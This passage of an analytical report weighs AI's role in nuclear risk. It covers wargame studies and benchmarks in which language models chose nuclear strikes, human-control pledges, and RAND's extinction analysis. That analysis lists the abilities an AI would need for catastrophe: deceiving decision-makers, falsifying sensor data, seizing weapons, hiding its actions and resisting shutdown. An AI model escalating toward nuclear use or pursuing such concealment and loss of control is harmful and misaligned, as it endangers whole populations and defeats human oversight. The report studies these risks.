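Long also suggested that AI could quickly add intelligence about how ready an enemy's nuclear forces were. This is sensible in principle, because a strange radar signal is more worrying if the enemy has just sent its submarines to sea. But both sides raise their readiness in a crisis, so the software would be quicker to mistake an ambiguous signal for an attack when leaders were already most afraid.

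The optimists have a stronger case for some of the more routine functions. In Long's view, AI might help prevent errors like the 2007 flight from Minot with live warheads, and targeting mistakes like the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also sees benefits in maintenance and planning, but insists on meaningful human control of nuclear decisions.

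Nobody outside government has the data to say whether using AI for early warning would reduce the risk. Engineers have many records of missile tests but none of a real nuclear attack. They could still learn a lot by staging false alarms in an exercise and seeing whether officers with the software caught more of them than officers without it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing people and software together in this way.

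### The King's College London simulations

In February 2026, news outlets reported that AI models had used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The figure came from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. He had three models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21.

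On every turn, each side assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, announced its own intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models picked from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne gave each option a number that the models couldn't see, and he counted anything from 450, a nuclear strike on a military target, upward as nuclear use.

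That definition is a little too broad. Two of the options above 450 were only threats to attack on a much larger scale, so fewer games may have included an actual strike.

The 95% figure has also caused confusion because two different results are both 95%. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it in the headline for games in which both sides made nuclear threats or gestures. Payne also reports that at least one side reached 450 in 95% of games, which Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives as 20 out of 21. The exception must be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns. Neither side did more in that game than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons.

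Nuclear use accounted for at most about a tenth of the models' choices, not 95%. The 21 games had 329 turns, and with two players that makes about 650 choices. By Payne's count, only 28 choices at 450 or above came before the last turn of a game. If both players had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70.

Full-scale nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately, on the fourth turn of one game. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme option and a random accident escalated it. Payne had given every nuclear move a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by up to three steps. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games. It argues that the difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude, which never reached full-scale war, may be little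 more than luck. That criticism of the comparison seems fair, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen a large nuclear campaign before one of the two accidental wars and a final warning of a strategic strike before the other.

GPT-5.2 reached the threshold for nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one deadline game, its stated reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". This is worrying for decision support, because real nuclear decisions come with deadlines too. But the deadline games also had different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

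The rules and scenarios encouraged escalation. A side generally gained territory by choosing a more aggressive option than its opponent, and enough territory won the game outright. In one scenario, the instructions told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

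No people played the game, so the study can't show whether models are more aggressive than human leaders would be under the same rules. Payne compared the results with history, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But real leaders know that they and their families could die, and they don't score points for territory.

### Later tests and criticisms

Two studies in August 2026 found very different rates of nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* tested eight models with multiple-choice questions about 76 crises involving real countries rather than invented ones. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, although some threatened to use them in about a fifth.

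Part of the gap arises because one study counts games and the other counts answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each. If every choice had a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. The large difference that remains probably reflects Payne's rules and how each side reacted to the other's escalation.

The benchmark also ran every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A president would be unwise to rely on advice that changes when someone asks again. Models also picked a nuclear option 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different strategies.

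In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in which launching guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. Several models launched almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when it was already winning, launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in, it launched 93% of the time after reasoning in English and 37% after reasoning in Japanese. These results are weak evidence about real crises, because launching always won and the prompt never mentioned civilians. But they show how much a seemingly harmless change to the instructions can affect whether a model launches.

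Panda and Reddie (2026), specialists in nuclear strategy and wargames, think many people drew the wrong lesson from the King's study. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, they argue that militaries run wargames to learn how people decide under pressure, and that they can only learn about models from a game between models. They weren't surprised that the models escalated, because language models learn from published writing about nuclear strategy, which is full of threats and contains much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely get into the training data.

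This explanation is plausible, though nobody has tested it by training a model on different material. The researcher Leo Keay got milder results when he supplied a model with military doctrine and historical cases and made it weigh escalation against restraint. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, he reports that nuclear use was usually limited and tended to begin when a country was about to lose a regional war. His exercises with human players showed a similar pattern.

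Panda and Reddie are right that these games can't predict what human leaders would do. But if a military used a language model to advise its commanders, the model's tendencies would be part of the danger. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. The studies give good reasons to distrust that advice in a nuclear crisis. They don't show how often a commander would follow it, so we can't use them to estimate how much AI adds to the yearly risk of nuclear war.

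### Promises of human control

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The best-known promise came in November 2024, when President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites their agreement as a sign of growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement about a launch.

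The promises differ in how much they cover. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. That covers much more, including the use of programs that check radar signals, which help inform the president but don't make the decision. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the broader American promise and said it would apply "in all cases".

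Congress wrote a narrower version into section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, as a statement of policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's order to use nuclear weapons. The section does not cover how the president reaches that decision. A president could follow an AI system's advice without question, and the military could still comply with the section as long as people passed on the order and turned the keys.

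Nuclear-armed states have not agreed on what human control means. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a person "in the loop" must select and approve each target before a weapon attacks. A person "on the loop" only supervises and can stop the machine. The American officials in The War Zone's report said people must always be in the loop or at least on it. When there are only a few minutes to act, a person who must notice a mistake and stop it is a much weaker safeguard than one who must approve the action first.

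The United Nations has not settled the question either. Governments submitted their views on military AI in response to General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024. Pakistan supported "meaningful human control" over the use of nuclear weapons and urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. Russia called human control of AI weapons an important constraint but opposed using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because it has no clear legal definition. Even with an agreed definition, governments would struggle to check each other's compliance, because none wants a rival to inspect its command software.

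### The Pentagon's plans and its dispute with Anthropic

While making these promises, the United States has been trying to adopt military AI faster. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" approach and treats adoption as a race. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that orders the Pentagon to speed up adoption again while keeping AI reliable and controllable. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules on autonomous weapons.

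Most of this effort has little to do with nuclear weapons. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon is concentrating on planning, intelligence, operations and office work, although it is also using AI to protect nuclear command systems from hackers. The Pentagon used AI to help with intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. There is no public evidence that the United States has given a language model any part in assessing a missile attack or recommending a nuclear strike.

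A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed how hard it is for an AI company to limit how a military uses its product. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to several developers of language models, at first to help officers with administrative work. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, says the Trump administration later pushed Anthropic to remove safeguards that required a human in the loop and kept its model Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon set a deadline in late February 2026. Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the company sued.

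The argument was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, so it isn't evidence that the Pentagon wanted Claude to launch missiles. But it is relevant to an idea raised at the Federation of American Scientists meeting, that AI companies should refuse to let governments use their systems for nuclear launch. One company's refusal would not achieve much if the government could buy a similar model from a competitor. A rule that binds the military itself would be more reliable.

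### Why a launch by AI may be unlikely

Peter W. Singer argues in an essay for AI Frontiers that no government is likely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. Some of his reasons are technical, such as that an enemy might fool the system by manipulating its incoming data, and that engineers have no data from real nuclear wars to train it on. But his main reason is political. He thinks that leaders want to make the most important decision of their lives themselves, that voters would punish a democratic leader who proposed giving it to AI, and that dictators are even less willing to share power.

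He also thinks militaries have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. They want it for conventional wars, where they have to find and hit thousands of moving targets, while nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence, but the most secret projects would probably not appear in published requests.

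The Soviet Union counts against Singer's claim about dictators. Long points out that Soviet leaders feared an attack that would kill them all, but did not trust their officers enough to give them launch authority in advance. They built the partly automatic Dead Hand system instead. A dictator with the same fears might well prefer AI to a general who could use the authority against him. Singer's argument is more convincing for the United States than for a country whose leader is nervous and has no clear successor.

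Singer doesn't conclude that AI is harmless. He argues that it is making people more likely to start a nuclear war, in three ways.

The first is arms racing. Countries have often accepted second place in older kinds of weapons. China, for example, deters the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. But many leaders believe that the winner of the AI race will dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently, so every advance by a rival looks like a disaster. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better model than Americans expected, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment". DeepSeek's success also suggests that a country can catch up, which weakens the case for panic. But leaders who believe they are about to lose for good may take dangerous risks, even if they are wrong.

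The second is miscalculation. A government can count enemy missiles in satellite photographs, but it can't easily tell how good an enemy's AI is or how it will perform in battle. Singer expects some leaders to overrate their own systems, as generals before 1914 overrated the advantage of attacking first. He also expects the first clash between two countries' military AI to surprise both governments. A conventional war that started this way could turn nuclear if one side began to lose badly.

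His third concern is weapons that shorten the time for decisions. Hypersonic glide weapons travel about as fast as ballistic missiles, but they fly lower and can change course, so radars see them later. Singer says that AI helps steer them and that they could cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. He probably gives AI too much credit, since engineers worked on such weapons long before modern AI. Satellites can still detect the heat of the rocket that launches them, so the main effect would be to give the president less time to wait for radar to confirm the warning.

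All three concerns are plausible, but none is quantified, and several more things would have to happen before any of them led someone to fire a nuclear weapon. In the two-factor model, arms racing and miscalculation would lead to more crises, while shorter warning times would raise the chance that a false alarm ends in a launch.

### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

AI could also make nuclear war more likely by helping one country find another's weapons. Nuclear-armed states hide some of their missiles on submarines or move them around on trucks, so that an enemy can't destroy them all in a surprise attack. A government that trusts these forces to survive can wait to see whether a warning is real. If it thinks an enemy has found them, it may feel it has to use its weapons before it loses them.

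Finding a missile truck or a submarine largely means noticing faint signs in huge amounts of data, which AI does well. American intelligence analysts already use machine learning to sort satellite photographs, because there are too many for people to view. The same methods could search for missile trucks leaving their garages or combine weak signals from many underwater sensors to find submarines.

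A country with several submarines at sea would still be hard to disarm. Suppose it has four and an enemy has a 10% chance of tracking each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy could track all four at once only one time in 10,000. If AI raised the chance for each submarine to 50%, that would become one time in 16. The real increase could be larger, because a method that found one submarine would probably find others. Britain usually has only one missile submarine on patrol, so the risk there would rise from 10% to 50%.

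These numbers are invented. There are good reasons to think hiding will remain possible. Sound behaves unpredictably in the ocean, software can't analyse signals that no sensor has picked up, and the side that is hiding can also use AI, for example to plan routes or make better decoys. An attacker would also have to destroy all its targets at almost the same moment. A leader who was 90% sure of finding every submarine would still face a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation.

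But a government might act as if it were in danger even when it isn't. Militaries keep submarine tracking highly secret, so no government can reassure a rival by showing how little it can see. A worried government might put its land-based missiles on higher alert, adopt launch on warning, build more weapons or give more officers the authority to fire. Any of these could make a mistaken launch more likely. Promises to keep launch decisions under human control don't address this danger, because the AI would be in the other side's surveillance system and a frightened person would still give the order.

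## Which AI catastrophe arguments would survive nuclear disarmament

Critics who want disarmament are right that it would end every scenario in which AI causes a nuclear war, provided nobody could build new weapons. Even if AI stayed as it is, a phishing email could no longer help anyone launch a nuclear weapon, a faulty warning program could no longer frighten a president into launching one, and no government would fear losing its nuclear deterrent to better surveillance.

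Most warnings about AI catastrophe, though, describe dangers other than nuclear weapons. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic warned publicly that AI might kill off humanity, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed the main fears, which did not include nuclear weapons. People might use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, or a system that had escaped human control might cripple infrastructure or help to build more powerful versions of itself.

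### AI without the weapons

The argument about engineered pathogens would hardly change, because no step in it involves a nuclear weapon. In a typical version, an AI system helps someone design a virus that spreads easily and kills most of the people it infects. That person makes and releases it, and the world fails to contain it in time. An international treaty has banned biological weapons since 1975, but the attacker in this scenario plans to make a new weapon and has no stockpile to give up.

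Biology is also less well protected than the nuclear field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI companies, argues in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that physical barriers and mature security greatly reduce the risk from AI to nuclear materials and facilities, and that biosecurity and cybersecurity lack the same protection. Disarmament would therefore close a route to catastrophe that is already hard to use and leave easier ones open.

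In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system pursues its own aims and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. For this to happen, according to Axios, a system would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. It wouldn't need nuclear weapons, but an arsenal would help it even if it never fired a missile, because a believable threat might make governments give in. Disarmament would remove that threat, but the system could still threaten to shut down a country's power stations.

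Nuclear disarmament would remove one way an AI-driven attack on power grids, water systems or hospitals could escalate. In 2018 the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a severe non-nuclear attack on infrastructure, so a large enough cyberattack could in principle lead to a nuclear strike. Even after disarmament, people would still die when the water and heating failed.

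Disarmament would weaken the argument about conventional war the most. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* warns that AI and other new technologies are blurring the line between nuclear and conventional conflict. In a disarmed world, a country losing a conventional war could not turn to nuclear weapons. The war could still be a catastrophe, since nuclear weapons caused only a small share of the deaths in the Second World War.

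Disarmament might make a conventional war between great powers more likely. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) writes that the near-certainty of nuclear retaliation has limited conflict between great powers since the late 1950s. He fears that a country with a large lead in AI could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could retaliate. Disarmament would remove that danger, but if he is right about deterrence, a country with much better military AI could then start a conventional war without risking nuclear retaliation.

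| Argument | What disarmament removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a nuclear war | All of it | Nothing, unless someone rebuilds the weapons |
| Engineered pathogens | Almost nothing | Design, production and release of a virus |
| Loss of control | Nuclear blackmail by the system | A system that people cannot correct or stop |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Nuclear retaliation | Deaths from failed water, power and health care |
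| AI-assisted conventional war | Escalation to nuclear use | The war, perhaps with less to deter it |

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether AI could wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate). Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

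*RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) reports that the RAND team considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear use. A government could include AI in its chain of decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. The deception might be propaganda about an enemy or falsified sensor data.

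None of these led to extinction. Vermeer writes that even if AI fired all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone because people are too numerous and too spread out. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

The team could not rule out extinction by pathogens. A virus that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. The hardest part would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves, so AI would have to hunt down the survivors.

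Geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make everywhere on Earth too hot to live. The report called this a "true extinction threat", as quoted by The Sociable, but found it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

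In all three cases, the team concluded, AI would need four things:

1. The aim of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died.

Disarmament affects only the second requirement, and only one of the systems that could meet it. It would also make the other systems slightly less dangerous, because the report considers attacks that combine several methods. A pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving towns. This helps explain why Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons even though he doubts that they could cause extinction. He also wants limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring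 for pandemics, but he opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose too many benefits.

The study's findings depend on its choice of three methods. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that a superintelligent system might use a method nobody has thought of. That is possible, but no study could test it. Its better objection is that a power-seeking system could take control without first killing everyone, and would then have as long as it needed to do so. The Observatory points out that the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. The example leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and could occupy the country. An AI system would need an equivalent, such as robots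 or people willing to work for it.

### A catastrophe can fall far short of extinction

RAND's finding about nuclear weapons concerns only extinction, and a nuclear war started by AI could be intolerable without causing it. In the studies that Martin Hellman cites, a war between India and Pakistan kills up to a billion people, about one in eight of the world's population. Even Noah Smith's much lower figure of 150 million deaths is about twice the toll of the Second World War.

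Nuclear disarmament would do little to reduce the risk of extinction, because the most plausible routes to it involve biology, chemistry or an AI system that nobody can stop. But it would remove a large part of the danger of an event that kills hundreds of millions of people, since nuclear war is one of the few ways we already know that could happen.

The two outcomes are also connected, since survivors of a collapse would, according to RAND's report, be far more vulnerable to the next disaster. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* suggests that the greatest long-term danger of nuclear war may be the collapse of civilisation, but admits that nobody knows how likely this is or whether the harm would last. In The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, two RAND researchers stress how resilient people have been,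 and two others reply that AI could threaten humanity's future without killing everyone.

### Nielsen's argument about power

RAND's first requirement was that AI must aim to cause extinction. But a person could have that aim instead and use AI to carry it out. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the debate focuses too much on whether a superintelligent system would go rogue. He thinks the basic danger is the power such a system would make available, whether people or the system itself used it.

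Michael Nielsen is a physicist who helped to develop quantum computing. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A deep understanding of nature gives people the power to do great good and great harm, and it is hard to get one without the other.
2. There may be undiscovered technologies that are cheap, easy to make and able to kill most of humanity. He calls these "recipes for ruin".
3. Superintelligent AI would speed up their discovery and let people with much less skill and money use them.
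4. Defences often depend on laws, institutions and new equipment, which take longer to put in place.

If Nielsen is right, making AI systems obedient would not be enough, because some developers would build systems without safeguards and others would remove the safeguards from existing ones. He cites an experiment in which researchers spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

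In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen calls the build-up of nuclear arsenals the worst case so far of science producing destructive power. He also cites Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, who knew of a way to make a bomb that was so easy he preferred to keep it to himself. Nielsen thinks thousands of small groups with nuclear weapons would be much more dangerous than nine governments with them. He says the difficulty of getting uranium or plutonium prevents this.

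Nuclear weapons are only an example in Nielsen's argument, and all four of its steps still stand if we delete every mention of them. His main example is an engineered virus. Another is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. The history of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also supports this. In the 1990s it bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium, but it got much further with the nerve gas sarin, which it used to kill people in Japan.

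Nuclear weapons are an important example because they are the only technology on Nielsen's list that has already given people the means to destroy civilisation. Disarmament wouldn't weaken them as evidence, since physicists would still have discovered how to build them. But they also support a more hopeful view, because the most destructive weapon so far needs rare material that governments could control, and no small group has built one in more than 80 years. An engineered virus might have no comparable bottleneck, or it might have several. Nielsen accepts that his case rests partly on simple models and informal reasoning, and that nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin.

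Nielsen also answers an objection much like the redundancy argument. A sceptic might say that his real worry is human ingenuity, with or without AI. He agrees, but replies that AI could quickly uncover what people might otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never found. Governments could dismantle the warheads that worry the nuclear critic, but they have no such option for a virus that does not exist yet.

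### The weapons without AI

Conversely, if AI disappeared and nuclear weapons remained, faulty chips, misread radar tracks and reckless leaders would be as dangerous as they were in 1980. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to figures from the research institute SIPRI reported in Al Jazeera's *Nuclear risks rise as powers expand and modernise arsenals*. About 4,000 were on missiles or at bases with bombers, and up to 2,200 were on high alert, ready to launch within minutes.

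The estimates of yearly risk by Hellman and by Barrett and colleagues would also stay much the same, because both rest on Cold War events. Removing AI would remove whatever risk it adds to those estimates, along with any help it might give in spotting a false alarm.

The number of nuclear-armed states would not necessarily stay at nine either. Semafor's *Nuclear proliferation gathers pace globally* (February 2026) reported that Poland's president wanted his country to pursue its own nuclear capabilities, and that Estonia and Latvia were open to a European deterrent based on French weapons. Much of this was driven by fear of Russia, which would remain even without AI.

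Removing either danger would therefore leave most of the other in place. A 2024 RAND assessment for the US government lists AI and nuclear war as separate hazards, alongside pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and severe climate change. The AI researcher Yann LeCun told Axios that an AI doomsday was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. He may be right, and that would be a good reason to spend more on preventing nuclear war, but the danger from AI can still deserve attention even if it is smaller.

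The redundancy argument can thus rule out only one row of the table above. A critic of the other rows has to argue against each one directly, for example by showing that laboratories could stop people from making a dangerous virus, or that engineers will be able to keep advanced systems under control. Smith considered the routes to extinction one at a time in his 2023 article, so he could later change his mind about viruses without changing it about nuclear war. An argument that survives disarmament may still be a bad one for other reasons.

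### Checking that the weapons are gone

In the thought experiment so far, the weapons simply disappear. In practice, governments would have to check that the others had disarmed and watch for anyone rebuilding. AI could help both the inspectors and anyone trying to evade them.

Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose that the United States and Russia use satellites to check limits on their arsenals. Satellite images can already show missile silos, bombers on airfields and submarines in port, and AI can help identify and count the bombers in radar images. Each side could also open silo doors or uncover the top of a missile as a satellite passed, so the other could count the warheads.

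Radar can reveal movement that happened when no satellite was overhead. Software compares two images of the same ground and picks out small changes, such as tyre tracks. Morić and Korda suggest laying metal chains across the roads to a warhead store, because a passing truck would shift them in a way radar could detect. AI could then alert inspectors to unusual traffic.

These methods work much better for large cuts than for abolition. A satellite can't tell a real warhead from a decoy, and Morić and Korda accept that it could miss a deception involving only a few weapons. Such a deception would matter most in a disarmed world. Inspectors would also have to find undeclared sites. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) include secret uranium mines, factories for bomb material and weapon stores among the targets for remote monitoring.

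Better sensors may also make governments less willing to let inspectors in. An article in War on the Rocks explains that the access that proves a country is complying with an agreement can also show an enemy where it is vulnerable. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) criticizes research on AI and satellites in arms control for looking almost entirely at the gains in transparency. Governments have more reason to forbid a photograph if AI can extract more military secrets from it.

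### Hiding a new weapon

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modelled the contest between hiding a nuclear programme and detecting it. AI could help a government design centrifuges and warheads with fewer specialists, and 3D printing could replace some of the imported parts that usually reveal a programme. Inspectors could use AI to search satellite images and trade records, but detection has tended to improve in sudden steps after a scandal.

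Their model gives each side a score, starting at 20 for concealment and 50 for detection. The larger detection's lead, the more likely it is that inspectors find a secret programme. When the scores are equal, the chance is about even. In the basic version, governments start a secret attempt once every 20 years on average. Adding up the attempts that escape detection over ten years gives an expected number, R, and the probability of at least one is:

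1 − e^(−R)

If R is 0.40, for instance, the probability is 33%. Allison and Herzog ran the model with concealment improving at three different rates. They also tested the effects of a large early investment in detection, and of governments making up to four times as many attempts once they thought they wouldn't be caught.

| Concealment at first doubles every | Usual detection | Early investment | Usual detection, more attempts | Early investment, more attempts |
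|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 2 years | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Investment in detection almost eliminates the risk in the slowest case. It achieves very little in the fastest case, where concealment overtakes detection in the second year with or without the investment. In the slowest case, language models level off at about the ability of a good graduate student. This now looks too optimistic, because they have already passed that level in some fields. But the score for concealment also depends on factories and materials, which don't improve as fast as software.

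The 76% figure depends mostly on an assumption about how often governments would attempt a secret programme. At one attempt every 20 years, the chance of an undetected programme within ten years would be only 39%, even if inspectors never found anything. The rest comes from assuming more frequent attempts, which Allison and Herzog say they based on plausibility, not precedent. They offer the model as a way to compare policies, not as a forecast.

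The model describes today's world, in which the countries likely to cheat have never had nuclear weapons. After disarmament, they would also include nine governments that have old designs and experienced engineers and would need much less help from AI. But inspectors would probably have more access than they do now, so the total risk could be higher or lower than in the table.

If AI did make secret rearmament easier, nuclear weapons would still give some reason to regulate AI after disarmament. When concealment improves very fast, Allison and Herzog expect more benefit from controlling the technology, including access to the AI models, and from giving governments fewer reasons to want the bomb. A world that had just abolished its nuclear weapons would have even more reason to do both, because a single country with a secret arsenal would face no nuclear-armed rival.

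## What comparing AI with nuclear weapons can and cannot show

Nuclear weapons would stay in the debate about AI even if governments eliminated them, because people would still compare AI with the bomb. Both researchers and politicians make this comparison. According to Angry Planet's *The ‘AI as Nuclear Weapons’ Obsession*, President Trump and the US Energy Department have repeatedly called American AI development "Manhattan Project 2.0", after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The redundancy argument doesn't address such comparisons, so they have to be judged separately.

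### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy uses a case we know to predict one we don't. Applied to AI, it has four steps:

1. Nuclear weapons have a certain feature.
2. That feature led to a known outcome.
3. AI has the same feature.
4. So AI will probably lead to the same outcome.

Step 2 is as easy to get wrong as step 3, though people mostly argue about step 3. Suppose a footbridge collapses, and the next village has a bridge by the same builder, painted the same green. The second village should close its bridge if bad welding caused the collapse, but the shared builder is no cause for alarm if a lorry hit the first bridge. The matching paint is irrelevant in both cases. The philosopher Mary Hesse similarly argued in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) that similarities support a prediction only if the shared features have some causal connection to the outcome.

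The same test applies to differences. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, list ten things that AI and nuclear weapons have in common and ten that are true only of AI. How much a difference matters depends on the question, so counting the items on each list wouldn't settle anything. Whether a company or a government built an AI hardly affects the death toll from a virus the AI designed, but it matters a great deal to anyone drafting a treaty.

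Nuclear history is also a single case, so it is hard to tell which parts of it were likely and which were luck. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age and still found the comparison valuable, because many of the works don't use it to make predictions. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, some warn against policies that failed, and some point out that leaders once took very radical plans seriously. These uses require less similarity between AI and nuclear weapons than predictions do, but they also prove less, since a concept can help describe AI without showing how dangerous it is.

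### Severity

Nuclear weapons prove that people can build something that can destroy whole societies. Before 1945, many sensible people would have doubted it. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". In August 1945 one B-29 bomber destroyed Hiroshima. Burning Tokyo that March had taken more than 300 of them, as Ankit Panda recalls in a 2026 paper for the Federation of American Scientists.

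This history is a good reply to anyone who says that no technology could threaten civilisation, or that experts would foresee the danger. But it doesn't show that AI is that dangerous. Most inventions since 1945 were also new and powerful, and they have not threatened civilisation. The bomb does because a chain reaction in a few kilograms of metal releases enormous energy. Anyone who thinks AI is as dangerous has to describe how it would do the damage. The arguments about engineered viruses and loss of control are attempts to do this.

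Physicists also had at least one false alarm. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere and burn the planet. His colleagues calculated that it wouldn't, and they were right. Physicists learned from studying the reactions themselves that Rutherford had been too dismissive and that Teller's worry was unfounded.

Nobody can yet do such exact calculations for AI. The experts who met at the Federation of American Scientists called the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons certain and fairly well understood, and those of AI uncertain and changing. That uncertainty is a good reason not to present AI as proven to be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, though it gives little reason to assume that AI is safe.

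In *Today's AI Threat* (2024), the Stanford researchers Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack compared AI to nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. They objected to equating AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack, as they thought the 2023 statement on extinction did. In their view, AI is already disrupting society through disinformation, polarisation and fake media, and the harm could spread from one system to another in ways that are hard to foresee.

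Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's comparison with nuclear winter fits gradual harm better than a comparison with exploding bombs does. Scientists did not publish the main studies of nuclear winter until the early 1980s, nearly 40 years after Hiroshima, which suggests that the worst effect of a technology may be one nobody has thought of yet. But nuclear winter would begin with an unmistakable event, while disinformation builds up slowly and people may adapt to it. The comparison also can't show that these gradual harms will ever add up to a catastrophe. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack would need evidence about AI to show that, as would the people they criticise.

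### Accidents

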